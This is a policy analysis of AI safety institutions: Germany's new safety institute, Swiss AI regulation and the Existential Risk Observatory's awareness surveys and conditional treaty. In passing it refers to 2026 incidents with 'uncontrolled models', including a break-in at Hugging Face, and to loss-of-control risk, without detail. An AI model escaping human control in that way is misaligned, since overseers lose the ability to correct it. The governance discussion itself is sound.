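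### Why closeness to regulators affects it too

The BNetzA recently became the central coordinator of AI Act supervision in Germany. Bundesnetzagentur (2026) explains that it will also supervise products in sectors that previously had no supervisory authority. General-purpose models remain the AI Office's responsibility, but the BNetzA can ask the European Commission to use its powers against a provider when this would help the BNetzA do its own job.

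A company might therefore hesitate to cooperate. Suppose it lets DE-AISI test an unreleased model, and the testers find a serious weakness. BNetzA staff learn of it through their work for the institute, and the agency asks the Commission to investigate. The company would have been better off, at least in the short term, if it had not shared the model. The same worry applies to the BSI, which has its own enforcement powers in information security.

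Pralle and colleagues suggest that the institute might share only general findings with the two agencies and withhold confidential information about individual developers. That will be hard while the two agencies form the institute's core.

Wählisch worries that the institute will discover a danger and nobody will act on it. He wants the government to decide in advance which authority can then demand changes, and when the institute must inform the BSI, the BNetzA or the AI Office. He adds that an institute that depends on companies' goodwill may criticise them too gently, and that companies can advertise a government test without disclosing its results.

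Both worries are reasonable, but easing one tends to make the other worse. If the institute never passes on what it learns about a particular model, companies have less to fear, but the AI Office may not hear about a dangerous product until it is on sale. A short list of findings that the institute must report, published before any company hands over a model, might be an acceptable compromise.

None of these arrangements would help if the US government decided who may use the most capable models, which is the kind of decision Dobrindt was asked about. A German institute with excellent staff, housed apart from regulators, could still have no model to test.

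### How much money?

| | Annual budget | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| KIRA's proposal, March 2025 | About €60 million | None |
| Bitkom's proposal, 2026, first two years | At least €50 million on average | Paid out as the institute recruits top experts |
| Bitkom's proposal, later years | At least €75 million | Long-term guarantee |
| British institute | £66 million (over €76 million) | Priority access to public computing capacity |

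KIRA and Bitkom disagree less than their figures suggest. Both used the British budget as a guide, but Fox and Leicht understood in 2025 that Britain expected to spend about €60 million a year. Bitkom puts the British staff at over 250, or roughly €300,000 per employee including computing and other costs. At that rate, KIRA's €60 million would fund an institute of about 200 people.

The launch announcement did not include a budget or the number of staff positions, according to Fame Systems, and neither ministry had answered a question about them by 1 September.

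### National security or all of society?

Bitkom wants the institute to study only frontier models and their effects on national security and sovereignty. The risks it names are offensive cyber capabilities, help with weapons of mass destruction, loss of control and mass manipulation. Bitkom would leave labour law, consumer protection, data protection and AI ethics to the bodies that already deal with them. It would also exclude AI competitiveness and data centres, a priority for KIRA.

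Researchers at DFKI want the institute to also cover privacy, ethics, human oversight, and AI in employment, healthcare, public services and law enforcement. Wählisch describes this as a choice between a specialist laboratory for frontier threats and a public institution that examines how AI affects people across society.

This disagreement resembles the older one between people who worry about catastrophe and people who worry about present harms, except that here an industry association sides with the first group. Bitkom's list of dangers could have come from a safety group. But Bitkom also has an interest in the outcome. It says its 2,300 members include nearly all the global players in the digital economy, and an institute that examined hiring software or medical chatbots would give many more of them reason to worry than one that tested a handful of frontier models.

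Bitkom's arguments are still good. An institute that had to cover hospitals, police forces and offices would have few people for each, and the government would learn nothing from that work about what the next Mythos can do. Bitkom also thinks that concentrating on a few tasks would protect the institute's technical reputation and make it harder for politicians to use the institute for their own purposes.

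Supporters of the wider remit can answer that the authorities responsible for these other matters may lack staff who can examine a model. Baum's "roof" would partly address this by linking the institute to those authorities. But an institute becomes less like the fast, specialised British one as it has to coordinate more interests.

The government has not clearly chosen either side. The council's decision in June was mainly about cybersecurity. Under the August announcement, the institute would also assess the opportunities and risks of advanced AI, strengthen the country's resilience and share security findings with business and civil society. This goes further than Bitkom wants, but it does not closely match the DFKI researchers' concern with privacy and work.

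Leaving the matter open is a problem because, as Pralle and colleagues point out, a developer deciding whether to share an unreleased model needs to know whether the institute will remain a scientific partner or might later move towards regulation.

### The contest between cities

Regional politicians argued about the location more than about the mandate. Saarland wanted the institute in Saarbrücken, which has DFKI, CISPA, two Max Planck institutes and branch offices of both the BSI and the BNetzA. The state's premier, Anke Rehlinger, offered financial help and said the state might pay the rent for a time. Bavaria campaigned for Munich, and individual members of the Bundestag backed Dresden and Darmstadt. Another possible site was Bonn, beside the BSI's headquarters.

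Berlin won the first phase because it is close to the ministries, which makes sense for a body that has to brief officials at short notice, sometimes perhaps on classified matters. The foreign intelligence service moved its headquarters from Pullach, near Munich, to Berlin for similar reasons. The government has not decided where the institute will be in its second phase, and Saarland intends to try again. Saarland has a chance because Germany traditionally spreads federal institutions around the country, although a site far from the ministries would suit a research laboratory better than an advisory service.

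### Who persuaded the government?

KIRA, a think tank with about two lobbyists, published a detailed plan for an institute more than a year before the council's decision, when few politicians were interested. The institute has the advisory role that KIRA described. The plan may have influenced the decision, but the similarity does not prove it.

But powerful organisations besides KIRA also wanted a national institute. Bitkom did, and so did the German AI Association, KIRA's opponent in 2023, which asked for one in *Schaffung eines AI Safety Institut* (2026). The association wanted Germany to be ready for cyberattacks that use AI. In the same document, it called for Germany and Europe to build their own AI systems for cyber defence, which companies that develop AI in Germany could hope to sell. It filed the request on 29 June, though, three weeks after the decision, so the request cannot have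 caused the decision. DFKI's head, Antonio Krüger, had also called for an institute after the 2026 international safety report came out.

Bitkom's proposal, like KIRA's, calls for a federally owned company, an exemption from the pay rule and eventual access to classified material. KIRA had proposed the company a year earlier, so Bitkom may have borrowed the idea. KIRA's article of March 2025 doesn't mention the other two points, and KIRA updated its register entry on 30 June 2026, so their origin is harder to trace. Both organisations were also copying the British institute, which would account for much of the similarity.

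Oddly, the industry association wrote about loss of control, while Fox and Leicht's article does not mention it and concentrates on hostile states, dependence on allies and Germany's place in the world. Perhaps KIRA thought this language would work better in ministries. If so, the choice was sensible, since a national security council made the decision. Because the article leaves out loss of control, the institute's interest in the subject is poor evidence of KIRA's influence.

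Even without KIRA, Germany would most likely have founded some kind of institute, given its promise in Seoul, the British example and the shock of Mythos. KIRA's contribution was probably to have a workable design ready when ministers suddenly wanted one. The decisions on the company, the pay rule and the BNetzA's role will be a better test of KIRA's influence, because it has taken a specific position on each and the government's easiest course is to leave things as they are.

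## Pour Demain and AI policy in Switzerland

Pour Demain, a Swiss think tank, writes proposals on AI and takes them to politicians and officials, much as KIRA does in Germany. It also works on EU rules, although Switzerland has no vote on them. The Swiss government wants as few binding rules as possible, and its plans so far contain nothing like the EU's duties for developers of the most capable models.

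### Working with a part-time parliament

Most members of the Swiss parliament have another job. Its two chambers, the National Council and the Council of States, meet for four regular sessions a year of about three weeks each, and members have few staff. Members who want to act on AI between sessions have to get expertise from civil servants, universities, companies or think tanks. Both small organisations with clear proposals and business lobbies can therefore get a hearing.

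A member of parliament can submit a motion instructing the government to prepare a law or take another step. The motion binds the government only if both chambers approve it, so a think tank needs allies in several parties.

David Marti leads Pour Demain's work on AI policy. According to Weblaw's *David Marti*, he has a background in physics, data science and technology policy, and previously worked at the Federal Office for the Environment and for a renewable energy company.

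### The 2022 proposal to monitor AI

Pour Demain held a workshop with the Franxini Project during parliament's summer session in 2022. The scientific think tank Reatch started the project to improve understanding between scientists and politicians. Members of the National Council, civil servants, researchers and business representatives discussed whether the government should monitor AI and who should do the monitoring.

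Reatch's resulting paper, *Monitoring artificial intelligence*, said that nobody knew how often AI systems made mistakes in the power supply or in sorting job applications. The government's work on AI mostly concerned its own administration, but most AI in Switzerland was used outside it. Members of the National Council had submitted the first motions for AI monitoring earlier that year, so the workshop was well timed.

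Monitoring was meant to detect safety risks, find sectors that could benefit from AI but hardly used it, show people where AI makes decisions about them, and give politicians better evidence. The participants suggested starting with two pilot projects.

One would examine a single use of AI in critical infrastructure, such as image recognition in hospitals. The Federal Office of Public Health or the conference of cantonal health ministers could commission it. A team in the administration or at a university would search publications, patents and hospitals' public statements, and survey hospitals if gaps remained. The results would show how widely hospitals use such systems and whether to collect more detail or move on to another application.

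The other project, "meta-monitoring", would work out what to monitor next. Researchers would draw up criteria and use them to rank areas such as self-driving cars, surveillance, social media and weapons. They would also compare monitoring methods, including surveys of IT managers, automated web searches and possibly scans of computer networks. Reatch wanted them to pay special attention to neglected subjects. Hardly anyone was discussing energy suppliers' use of AI, for example, although people were already arguing about its use in social media.

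The administration would commission the projects and set the questions, and universities would carry them out. This would make the results useful to politicians and build knowledge inside the government. But it would also let officials avoid awkward questions, since the scientists would not decide what to study. According to the paper, meta-monitoring could avoid this problem because a university or non-profit could start it alone and involve the administration once there were convincing results.

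The paper also addressed the objection that a state that singles out one technology might miss important developments in others. It answered that specialists would do better work on AI than a general technology monitor, and that the government could still watch other fields. This is a good answer if there is money for both. A harder problem was that Switzerland had no clear definition of AI, so each project would have to specify in advance which systems it covered.

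The most important limit was on the monitors' access. They would look only at products already on sale, and would learn no more about them than an ordinary customer could. Companies would find this easy to accept. The monitors could count the hospitals that use a product, but unlike Britain's AI Security Institute, they could not examine a model before its release. The workshop took place months before the release of ChatGPT, and the proposal treats AI as a collection of separate applications. It would have given Switzerland a better picture of AI in hospitals and power grids, but little warning of what a new frontier model could do.

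In October 2026, the government published a report on AI regulation by sector that is similar to one part of the proposal. It draws on a survey of all federal bodies, which is meant to show where authorities work with AI and where there are risks, according to Inside IT's *So will der Bund den Umgang mit KI regeln* (2026). The survey is a much smaller task than monitoring the AI that hospitals and companies use, which the 2022 workshop had identified as missing.

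Money may be part of the reason. According to Swiss IT Magazine's *Bund zeigt Zwischenstand der KI-Regulierung* (2026), the federal administration dropped two planned measures from its AI strategy in September 2026 because it had only 2 million francs to develop them. Earlier that year it had sought suppliers for data and AI services worth 57 million francs.

### Interviews in energy and health

Pour Demain later collected some of the missing information itself by interviewing experts from 38 Swiss organisations in energy and healthcare about their use of AI. The interviews are probably the basis of its 2023 study of AI in Swiss critical infrastructure, which Marti wrote with Tobias Häberli, Nicolas Zahn and Patrick Stadler.

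Pour Demain's *Navigating the AI Landscape in Switzerland* predicts that both sectors will adopt AI rapidly in the coming years. The expected benefits include more personal healthcare, less work for overstretched health professionals and a more resilient power grid. The experts were unsure who is liable for automated decisions. If software overlooks a tumour, for instance, the blame might fall on the doctor who relied on it, the hospital that bought it or the company that made it. They also worried whether they could use AI in a fair, secure and controlled way.

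Their most practical complaint was that AI lacked the evaluation schemes and certificates these industries have for other technologies. A hospital can buy a certified scanner without testing it from scratch, but it has little comparable help in choosing an AI system. The 2022 paper had already suggested that monitoring could lead to conformity tests and quality labels, and the interviews showed that potential buyers wanted them.

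Interviews on this scale are a good way to discover problems. If one organisation in ten had a particular problem and always mentioned it, the probability of hearing about it at least once in 38 randomly chosen organisations would be

1 − 0.9^38 ≈ 98 per cent.

They are much worse at showing how common a problem is. If half of the 38 reported it, the true share could easily be between a third and two thirds, even with a random sample. Organisations that agree to talk about AI may also be more interested in it than the rest. The findings are therefore better evidence for what a Swiss certification scheme should cover than for how many hospitals need one.

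### A Swiss think tank on EU law

Switzerland has no seat on the AI Board, where the EU's member states are represented. The European Commission says that it and the board confirmed the finished Code of Practice for general-purpose models as an adequate way for companies to show that they comply with the law. Swiss officials had no say in that decision, although Swiss users get many of the same models.

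A think tank is less constrained than a government here because it needs good contacts and arguments, not a vote. Pour Demain hired Jimmy Farrell, who had worked on the AI Act in the secretariat of the European Parliament's committee on the internal market and consumer protection. According to his OECD profile, *Jimmy Farrell*, he had also been a public affairs consultant, working with industry on EU digital and financial technology policy. He therefore knew the people who wrote the law and the companies that tried to change it. KIRA gained a similar advantage from Anton Leicht's time in the Bundestag.

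Farrell develops recommendations on how companies should build and deploy general-purpose AI. Tech Policy Press' *Jimmy Farrell* describes him as co-lead of the EU work. Many organisations pressed for strong rules, so the Code's safety and security chapter is little evidence of Pour Demain's influence.

Pour Demain can also influence policy through the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries that includes Switzerland. Farrell is a member of its expert group on AI incidents, and David Marti is in its group on AI risk and accountability, according to his OECD profile. Governments often borrow definitions from OECD groups, though the groups cannot fine anyone. The 2022 paper suggested using the OECD's or the EU's definition of AI instead of a Swiss one.

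### The government's plan

In February 2025 the Federal Council, Switzerland's government, decided to ratify the Council of Europe's convention on AI and bring it into Swiss law. The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation separate from the EU, and Switzerland is a member. The convention is meant to keep the use of AI compatible with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It applies to public authorities and companies acting for them, and leaves countries considerable freedom in how they deal with other companies.

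The Federal Council published an interim report on its plans on 28 October 2026. The table follows the account in Swiss IT Magazine.

| Part of the plan | Legally binding? | Content |
|---|---|---|
| General rules | Yes | Areas that affect fundamental rights, such as data protection, transparency and non-discrimination |
| Changes to other laws | Yes | Sector by sector as far as possible |
| Supporting measures | No | Industry dialogues, guidelines, industry standards and voluntary commitments |

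The Federal Office of Justice is responsible for the binding measures, which are due to go out for consultation in spring 2027. At that stage, cantons, parties and interest groups comment on a draft before it goes to parliament.

The voluntary part is further along. The Federal Office of Communications has published guidance that associations and companies can use to write their own AI codes. The EU's Code of Practice is also voluntary, but companies that don't follow it still have legal duties. A Swiss company that ignored the guidance would have such duties only if the general rules or a law for its sector imposed them. On this point the Swiss plan is closer to what Germany, France and Italy wanted for foundation models in 2023 than to what the EU adopted.

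### Is this enough for advanced models?

The government hopes its mix of measures will provide legal certainty while allowing for AI's rapid development and potential. Business representatives stress competitiveness. digitalswitzerland's *Artificial Intelligence* describes a Swiss AI Action Plan, which the membership association is developing with companies and federal authorities to secure the country's long-term competitiveness. The plan covers both governance and infrastructure.

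There is a good case for restraint. The agency that supervises the medical device market knows those products better than a general AI regulator would, and a detailed law might be out of date by the time it had passed through consultation, parliament and perhaps a referendum. Swiss companies that sell AI in the EU already have to comply with the AI Act, so a separate Swiss law could make them do similar paperwork twice. Switzerland is also a small market, so a foreign developer might withhold its model if Switzerland imposed requirements that no other country did.

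These arguments work well for diagnostic software or a system that sorts job applications, because each clearly falls under an existing area of law. A general-purpose model doesn't belong to any one sector. If one helped criminals break into a power company, energy law might require the company to protect itself better, but Swiss law, including its rules on data protection and discrimination, would not have required the developer to test the model for this ability beforehand. The same gap exists for the risk of losing control of a model.

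Switzerland can rely on the EU to some extent. A developer that makes a model safer to satisfy the AI Office will probably not sell the Swiss a more dangerous version. But the Swiss authorities cannot demand the developer's documents, and the AI Office works for the EU. If the office accepted a risk that worried Switzerland, the Swiss government would have no power of its own to intervene.

The gap could also affect a model made in Switzerland. Apertus, the open model that ETH Zurich helped to build, was trained with slightly less computation than the AI Act's threshold for presumed systemic risk. A successor trained with about 60 per cent more would cross it. Its developers would have to assess and reduce systemic risks to offer it in the EU, while the Swiss plans include no comparable duty.

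Switzerland could close much of the gap without a large AI law of its own by requiring developers of the most capable models to give a Swiss authority the safety documents they already prepare for the AI Office. This would address the complaint about duplicate paperwork, but the authority would need staff who can understand the documents, and the cuts to the federal AI strategy raise doubts about whether it would have them.

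### The 2027 summit in Geneva

Switzerland will host an AI summit in Geneva in June 2027, part of the series of government meetings that began at Bletchley Park. Geneva suits the summit because the United Nations has its European headquarters there and most countries have diplomats in the city. The Simon Institute for Longterm Governance, a Geneva think tank, works with these diplomats and with UN officials on AI and other long-term risks. Some of the diplomats represent countries that have no frontier AI developers and little influence in Washington or Brussels, but would still be affected by an AI accident.

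In July 2026 Albert Rösti, the minister responsible for communications, welcomed international governance of AI provided that it is "minimal", according to Swissinfo's *Switzerland against global over-regulation of AI, says minister* (2026). The government presented the broad outline of the 2027 AI summit five weeks later, as Swissinfo's *Switzerland sets out stall for 2027 AI Summit* (2026) reported.

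*Bundesrat Rösti will schwache KI-Regulierung* (Schurter, 2026) reported on 2 October that National Council members from every parliamentary group were calling for the summit to concentrate on global AI risks. Linda De Ventura, a Social Democrat from Schaffhausen, had submitted a motion with 14 co-signatories in the autumn session. It would instruct the government to use the summit to start work on a legally binding international agreement, as ambitious as possible, to control severe risks from particularly capable AI.

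This is close to what many safety campaigners want, and the Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam has also proposed a treaty. Inside IT's *Bundesrat lehnt ersten Vorstoss zum KI-Gipfel ab* (2026) reports that the government opposes the motion but shares some of the concern behind it. Parliament could still overrule the government, but both chambers would have to agree, and only the winter and spring sessions will finish before June. Fifteen signatures in a chamber of 200 are a small start. The support from all parliamentary groups that Schurter describes is more promising, though it is easier to agree that the summit should discuss risks than to vote for a treaty.

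A separate parliamentary group on AI, with about 30 members from both chambers, formed in the autumn under the presidency of Dominik Blunschy. Inside IT's *Parlamentarische Gruppe KI formiert sich* (2026) connects the group's timing with the summit and the coming consultation on Swiss law. The group wants good conditions for innovation as well as responsible use of AI, according to Netzwoche's *Neue parlamentarische Gruppe will KI-Standort Schweiz stärken* (2026), so it could ally with either side. It at least gives think tanks like Pour Demain a single place to find interested members.

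Outside parliament, the demands are more practical. ICT4Peace's *Geneva 2027 AI Summit Roadmap* (2026) found that the people and organisations consulted wanted reusable results, not only declarations. They agreed most on trustworthy and open infrastructure, practical governance tools, AI literacy and adoption, human rights and humanitarian questions, and help for smaller states. They also wanted meaningful participation by Global South countries in the preparations and a credible way to follow up on the results. Severe risks from frontier models were not among the main points of agreement.

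A treaty would take years to negotiate and would achieve little without the United States and China. Governments could also improve safety by agreeing on practical tools, such as a common format for reporting AI incidents or tests that a small country could run without an institute as large as Britain's. Rösti could probably accept either as minimal. A binding agreement would be harder for Switzerland to promote as host, because other governments could ask why its own plans contain no binding rules for the same models.

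## The Existential Risk Observatory: surveys, media work and a treaty proposal

The Existential Risk Observatory in Amsterdam wants the kind of binding agreement that the Swiss government is reluctant to pursue. Its proposed treaty would oblige governments to stop development of any AI model that public testers consider too dangerous. Most of its work is publicity, though, because it doubts that governments will act while so few voters know about the risk.

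### An energy engineer's foundation

Otto Barten studied theoretical physics in Groningen and sustainable energy technology in Delft, according to the podcast London Futurists. He then worked as an engineer and data scientist, and founded and sold a smart-charging company for electric cars. Barten (2023) writes in a biographical note for the OECD that he started the Observatory when he realised that existential risks were even more important than climate change. Van Heezik reported in the weekly *De Groene Amsterdammer* (*Losgeslagen superintelligentie*, 2023) that lectures by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom had influenced him.

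The Existential Risk Observatory is a foundation dating from May 2021. Its introductory post described it as self-funded. Its founders reasoned that most people had never heard of existential risk and that researchers had little reason to tell them. They expected greater public awareness to bring more money, talent and institutes to the subject, and more urgency among those who already knew about it. They had found no other organisation that specialised in informing the public about existential risk.

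They chose newspapers over social media, where they might have had to sensationalise the message to get attention. They first aimed to raise the number of articles mentioning existential risk in major Dutch outlets by at least 25 per cent by the end of March 2022. They had also considered whether publicity might cause panic or crowd out other important topics. After looking at social media responses to earlier articles in the *Guardian*, *The Economist* and elsewhere, they concluded that those articles had not done so to any significant extent. That was a weak test, since people who despair or lose interest may not post about it.

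In a November 2024 appeal for donations, Barten blamed low awareness for the failure of bills such as California's SB-1047, which dealt with the safety of large AI models. SB-1047 doesn't fit this explanation very well, because the state legislature passed it and the governor vetoed it.

### Articles, debates and money

TIME lists four opinion pieces by Otto Barten, published between February 2023 and November 2024. He wrote the second, which called for a pause in AI development, with Joep Meindertsma, the founder of the protest movement PauseAI. The Observatory also placed around 20 items in other media over those two years.

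By late 2024 the Observatory had held four debates, in which people such as Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell met members of parliament and journalists from *TIME* and *The Economist*. It timed some to precede the government summits on AI. Barten believes the debates helped steer the summits towards existential risk, but the appeal gives no example of a decision that changed.

Hind Dekker-Abdulaziz, a member of parliament for the liberal party D66, took part in one debate, at the Amsterdam venue Pakhuis de Zwijger. Parliament had recently passed her motion on AI safety research unanimously, so the debate can't have caused the motion. Dekker-Abdulaziz (2023) asked the government to consider how it could encourage such research, for instance through NWO, the Dutch research council. She justified the research by the need to keep AI in line with society's norms and values, an aim that people with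 no fear of extinction could also support.

The Observatory's funders have included the Survival and Flourishing Fund, the Long-Term Future Fund and the International Center for Future Generations, but Barten described their grants as relatively modest. In November 2024 the organisation had enough money to operate for about five months. Barten told donors that $35,000 would fund roughly two articles in leading media and ten supporting ones, $20,000 would fund a debate, and $18,000 would fund a paper on the treaty.

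### Testing what people learn from an article

Unusually for a campaigning group, the Observatory tested whether its method works. It summarises the first study in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication*. Alexia Georgiadis recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research, and divided them into ten groups of 50. Each group read one article or watched one video about the danger of AI.

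Before and afterwards, participants ranked the three events they thought most likely to cause human extinction within a century. Georgiadis counted awareness as higher if someone added AI to the list or moved it up. Between 26 and 64 per cent of each group did so, with an average of 40 per cent. Participants' average estimate of the probability that AI would cause human extinction within the century rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent. Support for military involvement in AI development did not rise, which matters because frightened people might have wanted their own army to get the technology first.

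The Existential Risk Observatory's follow-up, *AI X-risk in the News*, tested seven items on 350 Americans in April 2023. One was Barten's first article for *TIME*, written with the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy.

| Item | Share with higher awareness | Average rise in estimated probability, in percentage points | Average rise in concern, on a scale of 0 to 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The Economist* | 52% | 8 | 1.5 |
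| CNN | 48% | 9 | 1.5 |
| CNBC | 48% | 9 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky | 48% | 11 | 1.3 |
| *TIME*, by Barten and Yampolskiy | between 30% and 48% | 4 | 1.3 |
| Fox News, video | about 30% | 8 | 0.7 |
| Fox News, article | about 30% | 4 | 0.9 |

The Observatory suggests that trusted outlets persuade more people. Over 80 per cent of participants had some trust in the four most effective sources, compared with under 60 per cent for Fox News. But with 50 people per item, even the 22-point gap between *The Economist* and Fox News has a margin of error of about 19 points, and the smaller differences could be due to chance. The items also differed in length, format and argument.

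A larger problem is that neither study had a control group. People who are asked the same question again right after watching a video about AI and extinction can easily guess which answer the researchers hope for. The main measure also counts every move up the list as a success and ignores every move down, so careless answers push the result upwards. The average probability doesn't have this second fault, because rises and falls cancel out.

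The studies also do not establish how long the effect lasts. The first cited earlier research in which about half of such effects persisted, and the second looked only at the short term. In 2024 Barten told donors that 34 to 50 per cent of readers newly connected AI with extinction, and that about half of this effect remained. The one-half estimate probably came from other people's research.

These figures matter for the claim that publicity is a cheap remedy. Suppose $35,000 paid for articles that 100,000 people read attentively. If 17 to 25 per cent of them gained a lasting awareness, the cost would be about $1.40 to $2.10 for each person made aware. But ordinary readers, unlike paid participants, can stop after the headline, and those who finish an article on extinction may already have known about the subject.

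### Awareness from year to year

The Observatory has also used the question about three causes of extinction to track American opinion over time. A participant counts as aware if their list includes AI, "robots" or "computers", but not if it includes only "technology". Its report *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* gives the latest figures.

| Survey | Share who named AI |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% |
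| April 2023 | 12% |
| April 2024 | 15% |
| December 2025 | 24% |
| Summer 2026 | 34% |

With about 300 participants, the latest rise of 10 points could be anywhere from 3 to 17, so awareness among such participants almost certainly grew. It is less certain that awareness is growing faster than before, and the Observatory calls that conclusion speculative. The estimated level of awareness is even less reliable, because people on Prolific are not typical Americans. A reader of the first study pointed out that 74 per cent of its participants had preferred Joe Biden to Donald Trump, and advised the researchers to reweight their sample.

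Readers of Existential Risk Observatory's *24% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk* also criticised the survey's wording. They argued that it counts people as unaware if they know the argument about AI but think nuclear war, climate change or a pandemic more likely, and that two people who both name AI may disagree enormously about how likely extinction is. Barten doubted that either point made much difference. He defended the open question because many people who are asked directly for a probability give a number, sometimes a high one, even if they see no existential risk from AI. He has a point, since any question that mentions both AI and extinction suggests the connection he wants to detect. But the open question also means that his percentages aren't comparable with those of polls that ask directly whether AI threatens humanity.

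The rise is weak evidence of the Observatory's own influence. Barten attributes the latest increase to faster progress in AI and to media attention after that summer's incidents with uncontrolled models. The series also covers only Americans, although the organisation was founded to inform the Dutch.

The theory is weakest at the step from awareness to policy. The Observatory reports that people who are aware of the risk often support strong measures such as a government-mandated pause, but so do some who are unaware. People may therefore support regulation for other reasons, and learning about extinction risk may change fewer votes than the theory assumes. In December 2025, Barten still thought it unlikely that a majority would back regulation aimed specifically at extinction. One reader replied that if a quarter of the public already put AI among the top three dangers, the work of raising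 awareness was nearly done. If that reader is right, the Observatory would now do more good by spending its money on turning concern into law.

### How the Conditional AI Safety Treaty would work

Barten proposed a treaty in *TIME* in November 2024. Existential Risk Observatory's *Proposing the Conditional AI Safety Treaty* explains that it builds on "if-then commitments", in which a developer or state promises in advance what it will do if a model turns out to have a specified dangerous ability. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio and others had recommended such commitments in the journal *Science*. In Barten's version, the commitments would be triggered if AI came too close to loss of control.

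Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, worked out the details and widened the trigger to include misuse and other malfunctions. Their treaty would work as follows:

1. National AI safety institutes set a threshold for the computation used in training, and revise it when necessary. Cloud companies identify their customers and report how much computation they use, so that authorities can find developers above the threshold.
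2. Those developers let the institutes, or other public bodies, test each model at intervals during its development, with access to its inner workings. Accredited private auditors can check the company's security and risk management.
3. The institutes decide whether the model poses an unacceptable risk. They may require a "safety case", a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level.
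4. If the institutes find the risk unacceptable, the states that signed the treaty must ensure that development of the model pauses.
5. Governments verify one another's compliance. They can trace chips through customs and financial records, look for data centres by satellite and by their power consumption, and carry out inspections. An international body might do the inspecting, to reduce suspicion between states.

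The treaty would ideally cover military models too. Some rival proposals would let a single international laboratory build models that nobody else may build, but Scholefield and colleagues make no such exception. They don't propose their own threshold, and those in the proposals they reviewed range from 10^21 to 10^25 operations. A threshold of 10^24 would cover Apertus, the Swiss open model, but one of 10^25 would not.

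### Who decides that a model is too dangerous?

The treaty's trigger depends on tests that Scholefield and colleagues themselves describe as immature. Small changes to a prompt can alter the result, and nobody can anticipate every way a model might do harm. A model that fails a test of a dangerous ability is probably safe in that respect, but one that passes isn't necessarily dangerous. For example, a model might answer questions about biology correctly but be unable to help an amateur make a weapon, which is much harder.

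Their reply is to combine several kinds of evidence and to make the developer responsible for convincing the institutes. This leaves a problem unresolved, because the British institute has stated that tests cannot currently certify a system as safe. If the institutes took the burden of proof literally, they would have to stop every model above the threshold at once, although the TIME article presented the treaty as a way to avoid unnecessary obstruction for now. If they accepted weaker evidence, they might approve a model that only appeared safe. Much would depend on how cautious the institutes were. The paper also has no rule for when a pause ends.

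Supporters of the treaty have a better answer to the objection that nobody knows when the danger will arrive. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* argues that a conditional agreement suits this uncertainty because it limits development only when a serious threat is close. Negotiations would still have to start early. Barten warned in 2024 that, after another breakthrough, a few months of training might be enough to produce AI with general human-level abilities.

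### Could states cheat?

The United States and China may each refuse to regulate AI unilaterally for fear of helping the other. *US-China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* calls a treaty the classic solution to this problem, but a treaty would work only if each side could tell whether the other was complying.

Training a large model takes many specialised chips, which come from a few suppliers and are easier to trace than software. Scholefield and colleagues rank customs and financial intelligence as the most feasible way to check compliance, followed by remote sensing, inspections and devices built into the chips. The easier methods, such as customs records and satellites, can show that a data centre exists, but not whether it is training a forbidden model or serving ordinary customers. Chips that could report this need more research, and governments might have to replace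 or refit those already in use. Checking compliance becomes harder still if computing power spreads to more owners.

The Chemical Weapons Convention provides a precedent for inspections by letting a state that suspects another of cheating request a "challenge inspection". Testing is more delicate because an institute may get deep access only to models from its own country, so America and China would have to accept each other's test results. When the paper appeared, China had no official national institute, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work.

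Scholefield and colleagues suggest sharing the benefits of AI, or restricting trade in AI products with countries outside the agreement, to make membership attractive. According to research they cite, treaties on trade and finance have a better record than others, especially when they include enforcement. But each government would have to enforce a pause against its own companies and perhaps its own army, and trade penalties might not outweigh a decisive military advantage.

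Some researchers prefer voluntary standards and existing institutions because they don't expect a treaty soon. Scholefield and colleagues accept that a treaty may require a change in how the public and politicians see the risk. They also suspect that people will respond only to concrete harm, so they want companies to report incidents. This is a sensible addition to the Observatory's original theory that explanation alone would bring about much of that change.

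### Dutch objections to talk of extinction

Roel Dobbe, a computer scientist at Delft University of Technology, told van Heezik in 2023 that talk of extinction distracts from existing risks. He argued that such talk helps technology companies avoid regulation by moving the discussion to problems they might cause later. He also objected to building safety into a model through alignment, because he said safety depends on how people use a system in a particular setting. He compared the model to a hammer, which no manufacturer can make safe for every use.

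The dispute had already divided Dutch campaigners that June, when Meindertsma helped organise a petition asking politicians to take control of AI. He had given existential risk more space in an early draft, but expected this to lose signatories, so the final text focused on prejudice, disinformation and privacy. The digital rights group Bits of Freedom and the Amsterdam research institute Waag Futurelab still refused to sign. Meindertsma saw no conflict between the two concerns, and said that people who worry about extinction also pay attention to other dangers.

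Van Heezik also drew attention to the Observatory's funding. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, helps finance the Observatory and owns part of Anthropic, which markets itself as the safer AI company and could profit if the public worries more about safety. Readers of the Observatory's articles should know this. But the Observatory's proposed treaty would also let governments stop Anthropic's training, which a company trying to escape regulation would be unlikely to want.

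Dobbe's suspicion therefore applies better to companies that warn of distant dangers while lobbying against present rules than to the Observatory. His point about attention is harder to answer. Georgiadis measured whether people moved AI up a list of extinction risks, but not whether they then cared less about discrimination or surveillance. A study that measured both could test Dobbe's claim.

### The response in The Hague

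In December 2024 the Dutch intelligence services and the national counterterrorism coordinator concluded that AI taking control of people was "for now" no threat to national security. They considered hostile people using AI a greater danger. On 25 September 2026 Nicolaï (2026), a senator for the Party for the Animals, asked whether that summer's incidents, including the break-in at Hugging Face, had changed this judgement. He also asked which authorities could stop an AI system that became dangerous without any hostile person behind it.

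Two weeks earlier, Stoffer (2026) had asked in the lower house about warnings from Anthropic staff, in *De veiligheidsrisico's van geavanceerde kunstmatige intelligentie*. Chris Stoffer leads the SGP, a small Calvinist party, so concern about the subject extends across very different parts of Dutch politics. Both politicians referred to news reports, which partly supports Barten's belief that the press can put existential risk on the political agenda. But the reports were about a real incident and warnings from inside the industry, not the Observatory's articles.

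Aerdts (2026) answered questions from the MP Stoffer on behalf of the government on 26 October, in *Antwoord op vragen van het lid Stoffer over de veiligheidsrisico's*. *Kabinet ziet niets in verbod op superintelligente AI* (Cedar News, 2026) reported the same day that the cabinet opposed a ban on superintelligent AI, meaning systems far more capable than people. But the cabinet acknowledged the concerns and did not rule out that rapid progress could eventually create risks that disrupt society.

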